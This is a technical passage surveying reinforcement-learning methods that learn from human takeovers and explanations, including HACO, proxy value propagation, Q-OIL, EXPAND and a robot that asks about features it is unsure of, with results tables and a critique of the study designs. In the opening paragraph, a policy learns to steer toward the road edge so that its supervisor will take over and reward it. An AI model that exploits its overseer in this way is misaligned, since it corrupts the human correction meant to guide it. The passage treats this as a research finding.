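HACO uses no reward function, so engineers don't have to decide how much progress to give up for safety. But the policy can exploit its supervisor. When Li and colleagues removed the penalty for interventions, the policy learned to drive towards the edge of the road, which forced the supervisor to take over and supply highly valued actions. The policy then failed every test drive without a supervisor.

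The penalty is

C = 1 − cos(angle between the two actions)

where each action combines steering and acceleration. If the policy accelerates straight ahead and the person brakes, the actions point in opposite directions and the penalty is 2. If the policy was already braking when the person took over, the penalty is 0. This allows for human reaction time, because the policy may have begun to correct itself before the person presses the paddle. With a fixed penalty for every takeover, the policy learned not to move at all.

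Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, use a simpler rule. The person's action gets a value of +1 and the action they overrode gets −1. Q-learning without rewards then spreads these values to other situations:

Q(s, a) moves towards γ max Q(s′, a′)

If the trainer slows down beside a van, slowing there gets a value of +1. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, the value of an action that leads to that moment moves towards 0.9, and the value of the action before it moves towards 0.81. Without this spread of value to earlier actions, the success rate in test drives fell from 86% to 22%.

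| Method | Safety violations in training | Steps driven by the person | Success in new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary RL method | 2,768 | 0 of 1,000,000 | 82% |
| HACO, original experiment | 30 | 8,316 of 30,000 | 83% |
| HACO, rerun by Peng and colleagues | 130 | 19,200 of 40,000 | 14% |
| Proxy value propagation | 77 | 14,600 of 40,000 | 86% |

HACO's original result took about 50 minutes of one person's time. HACO had 92 times fewer violations during training than ordinary RL, mostly because its training was much shorter. Per thousand steps, HACO had about 1.0 violation and ordinary RL about 2.8. The resulting policy was also overcautious, because people usually intervened by slowing the car down.

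The rerun is a reason not to rely on any single figure. All three of HACO's designers also worked on the later paper, so the poor result can't be blamed on rivals running the method badly. The rerun used a keyboard instead of a steering wheel and apparently happened only once. The person, the controls or luck may affect these results as much as the method does.

Peng and colleagues also derive a limit on how often the person and the policy together do something the person doesn't want:

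unwanted actions per step ≤ κ + εψ

Here κ is the share of steps in which the person lets an unwanted action through, ψ is the share in which they drive, and ε is their own error rate. With invented values of κ = 1%, ψ = 30% and ε = 2%, the limit is 1.6%, most of which comes from missed faults. An explanation could lower κ by revealing faults, or ε by improving the corrections.

Some faults are invisible to a trainer who only watches. The brake-light policy slows correctly near the van when another car is braking, so the trainer doesn't take over, and proxy value propagation treats that as approval. The trainer could approve the shortcut hundreds of times before the policy reaches a hidden crosswalk on an empty road.

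### Imperfect teachers

Both methods assume that the person's action is better than the policy's. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with eight people who supervised a simulated robot in three tasks. Their corrections were worse than ordinary demonstrations, and people tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress rather than when a single action was bad. Q-OIL therefore treats a correction as a suggestion. A bonus encourages the policy to try the person's action, but the task's reward determines that action's long-term value.

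A trainer who waits for progress to stall would miss the problem with the brake-light policy, because the car keeps making good progress as it passes the hidden crosswalk. People probably react faster to danger in a car than to a stuck robot, but the crosswalk may not look dangerous until someone steps into it.

Showing trainers where the car is heading could help them intervene earlier. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), trainers see the path the car would follow if it kept repeating its proposed action. When a trainer takes over, the policy also learns to prefer the trainer's action at the next few predicted positions. If the prediction extends too far, a trainer who brakes for a crosswalk may teach the policy to slow on the clear road beyond it. In simulated driving, policies learned faster with this method than with proxy value propagation,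 but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the display.

Predictable behavior can also make a policy easier to supervise. When Peng and colleagues added random variation to the policy's actions, trainers found its sudden swerves hard to respond to. In CARLA, another driving simulator, success fell from 73% to 20%, although trainers drove nearly twice as many steps. The random version also used a different learning algorithm, so the trainers' difficulties may not account for the whole drop.

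Other researchers are trying to reduce the human work. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second program to decide when and how to correct a robot, and keeps human takeover as a fallback. According to *ParkingWorld* (2026), the H-DSAC method has extended proxy value propagation to real-world driving. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that fewer interventions don't necessarily mean a better policy, because failures may have increased.

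### A robot that names what it is unsure about

None of these methods tells the trainer why the policy errs. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tested a method that tells people which part of a task their demonstrations left unclear. A robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a table and should keep it upright and low, away from a laptop and away from people. The software scores a path as

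R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

where each φ measures one feature, such as distance from the laptop, and each θ is the weight the person gives it. The software has to infer the weights from demonstrations. If people pass the laptop at very different distances, they may not care about it, or they may have been concentrating on the mug. The demonstrations alone can't show which.

The method works in four steps:

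1. Measure how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. Compare this with simulated demonstrators who did or didn't attend to the feature, and pick out the features that people probably neglected.
3. Name the neglected feature and ask for new demonstrations that focus on it.
4. Learn about that feature mainly from the new demonstrations, and about the others mainly from the old ones.

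Twelve people then taught a real robot arm by guiding it with their hands. Each person responded to three kinds of request, in varying order. The robot either asked for a demonstration without offering any guidance, first showed the path it currently considered best, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Participants gave three demonstrations for each kind of request in each of two tasks, 216 in all. The researchers chose the neglected feature, so the explanation was always correct.

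They measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward. A change of 0.01 is 1% of the range between the worst and best test paths.

| Request | Software assumes a focus on the neglected feature | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | No | −0.018 |
| Robot shows its path | No | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | Yes | +0.021 |
| Robot names the feature | No | −0.017 |

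In the main analysis, naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001). But when the software treated old and new demonstrations alike, the demonstrations from that request were no more useful than the others (last row). When the software assumed a focus on the neglected feature for all three requests, naming the feature still did slightly better, but not significantly. With only twelve people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

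The explanation seems to have helped mainly because it let the software reasonably assume which feature each demonstration was about. Participants overwhelmingly reported emphasising the feature that the explanation named. When they watched the robot's path instead, they often emphasised the wrong feature, even though videos had been the best format for identifying a game agent's goal.

Naming one feature also led participants to neglect others. When the robot asked about distance from people, participants' distance from the laptop varied 3.4 times as much as without guidance. Merker and colleagues reduce the harm by giving new demonstrations little weight on features the robot didn't name, but a method that simply copied the demonstrations would also learn the inconsistent behavior around the laptop. The request was also ambiguous. When told that the robot was uncertain about the laptop,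 some people showed a safe working distance, while others moved as far away as possible.

Participants didn't find the task significantly easier with the explanation. Five preferred it, five preferred seeing the robot's path and two preferred no guidance.

### Explanations from the person to the machine

The trainer can also give explanations to the policy. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents EXPAND, a method in which people judge an action as good or bad and mark the parts of the image that matter. The program then blurs the rest of the image and trains the network to give the original and blurred images the same action values.

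Suppose a trainer approves of slowing near the van and marks the van and the crosswalk. The program then blurs the brake lights of the car ahead, which the trainer did not mark. A network that relied on the brake lights would assign the actions different values in the original and blurred images, so training would weaken that reliance. If the trainer marked the brake lights too, the reliance would remain.

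Guan and colleagues first used programs to supply the judgments and marks. In three of five tasks, EXPAND needed about a third fewer judgments than methods that learned from judgments alone. When human trainers worked with the driving game Enduro for 30 minutes, they gave an average of 2,026 judgments if they also made marks and 2,405 if they did not. EXPAND still learned better, although each method had only three runs.

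The network did not learn a usable policy in any of the five tasks when it was trained to produce a saliency map that matched the marks. Guan and colleagues suspect that matching the marks conflicted with earning reward.

### Better information or more attention

An explanation might improve a correction because of its content, or just because it makes the person pay more attention. Merker and colleagues' comparisons can't separate these effects, since the request that named a feature was also more specific than the others. A better experiment would use four requests of similar length:

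| Request | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Show the task again | The effect of more demonstrations |
| Take extra care over all four goals | The effect of general attention |
| Focus on a feature chosen at random | The effect of narrowing attention |
| Focus on the neglected feature | The added effect of correct content |

The software would have to process all the demonstrations in the same way. If asking about a random feature worked as well as asking about the neglected one, the explanation's content would not be the cause of any improvement. In simulations by Merker and colleagues, asking about the neglected feature generally worked better than making random requests. But the simulated demonstrators were designed to follow every request, whereas people may misunderstand a request or already be attending to the right feature.

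The evidence that the content of the explanations mattered is stronger for EXPAND. Ordinary blurring and cropping, which ignored the marks, didn't help, so the benefit didn't come merely from having more training images. Greater attention from the trainer doesn't explain the results with simulated trainers either, because a program doesn't concentrate harder when it has to mark an image. Attention may have contributed in the test with human trainers. Researchers could check by asking trainers to mark the images and then discarding the marks before training.

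### Faults that the vocabulary cannot name

Merker and colleagues' software can query the trainer only about features on its list. Suppose a driving version listed speed, comfort and distance from parked vehicles, but not hidden crosswalks. If a trainer repeatedly demonstrated slowing beside a van that hides a crosswalk, the software might infer that cars should slow beside every parked vehicle, without ever querying the trainer about the crosswalk.

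HACO and proxy value propagation don't need such a list. A takeover can correct a fault that nobody has named, as long as the network's inputs contain the necessary information. Takeovers alone couldn't have taught the CW-Net planner about cyclists, for example, because it had no suitable input for them. EXPAND's trainers can mark anything visible without naming it, but not a pedestrian hidden behind the van.

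*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a method that lets people edit the list of features in their own words. In a study where 12 participants watched a simulated robot arm, the method learned their preferences by the end of a series of corrections, while competing methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. Participants could compare the robot's path with the correct one at each stage, whereas someone training the brake-light policy would first have to notice that something was wrong.

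### The same information on the road

Merker and colleagues' participants spent about 16 seconds on each demonstration after hearing the request, without time pressure. A trainer who learns that a policy is uncertain about hidden crosswalks can set up 20 empty streets and demonstrate slowing on each, but a supervising driver who gets the same message near the van has about two seconds to act.

HACO's trainers also had to react in real time, so their task was closer to that of a driver supervising an automated car. But their sessions lasted about an hour, with at least three hours' rest afterwards, and they drove for 28% of the steps, which probably kept them alert. Peng and colleagues assume that the trainer stays attentive throughout, which the operator in Tempe failed to do.

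Drivers' takeovers can still become training data, but they are harder to interpret. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) warns that average drivers don't intervene as consistently as these methods require. One driver may brake near the van because of the crosswalk, and another because she wants to park. *Improving While Deployed* (2026), a paper on learning from imperfect takeovers, describes DRARL, a system that identifies the reason for a takeover and generates similar scenes for training. If it correctly identified the crosswalk as the reason, engineers could train the policy on many versions of the street in which no other car brakes. If it mistook the braking for an attempt to park, training on the new scenes would not correct the shortcut.
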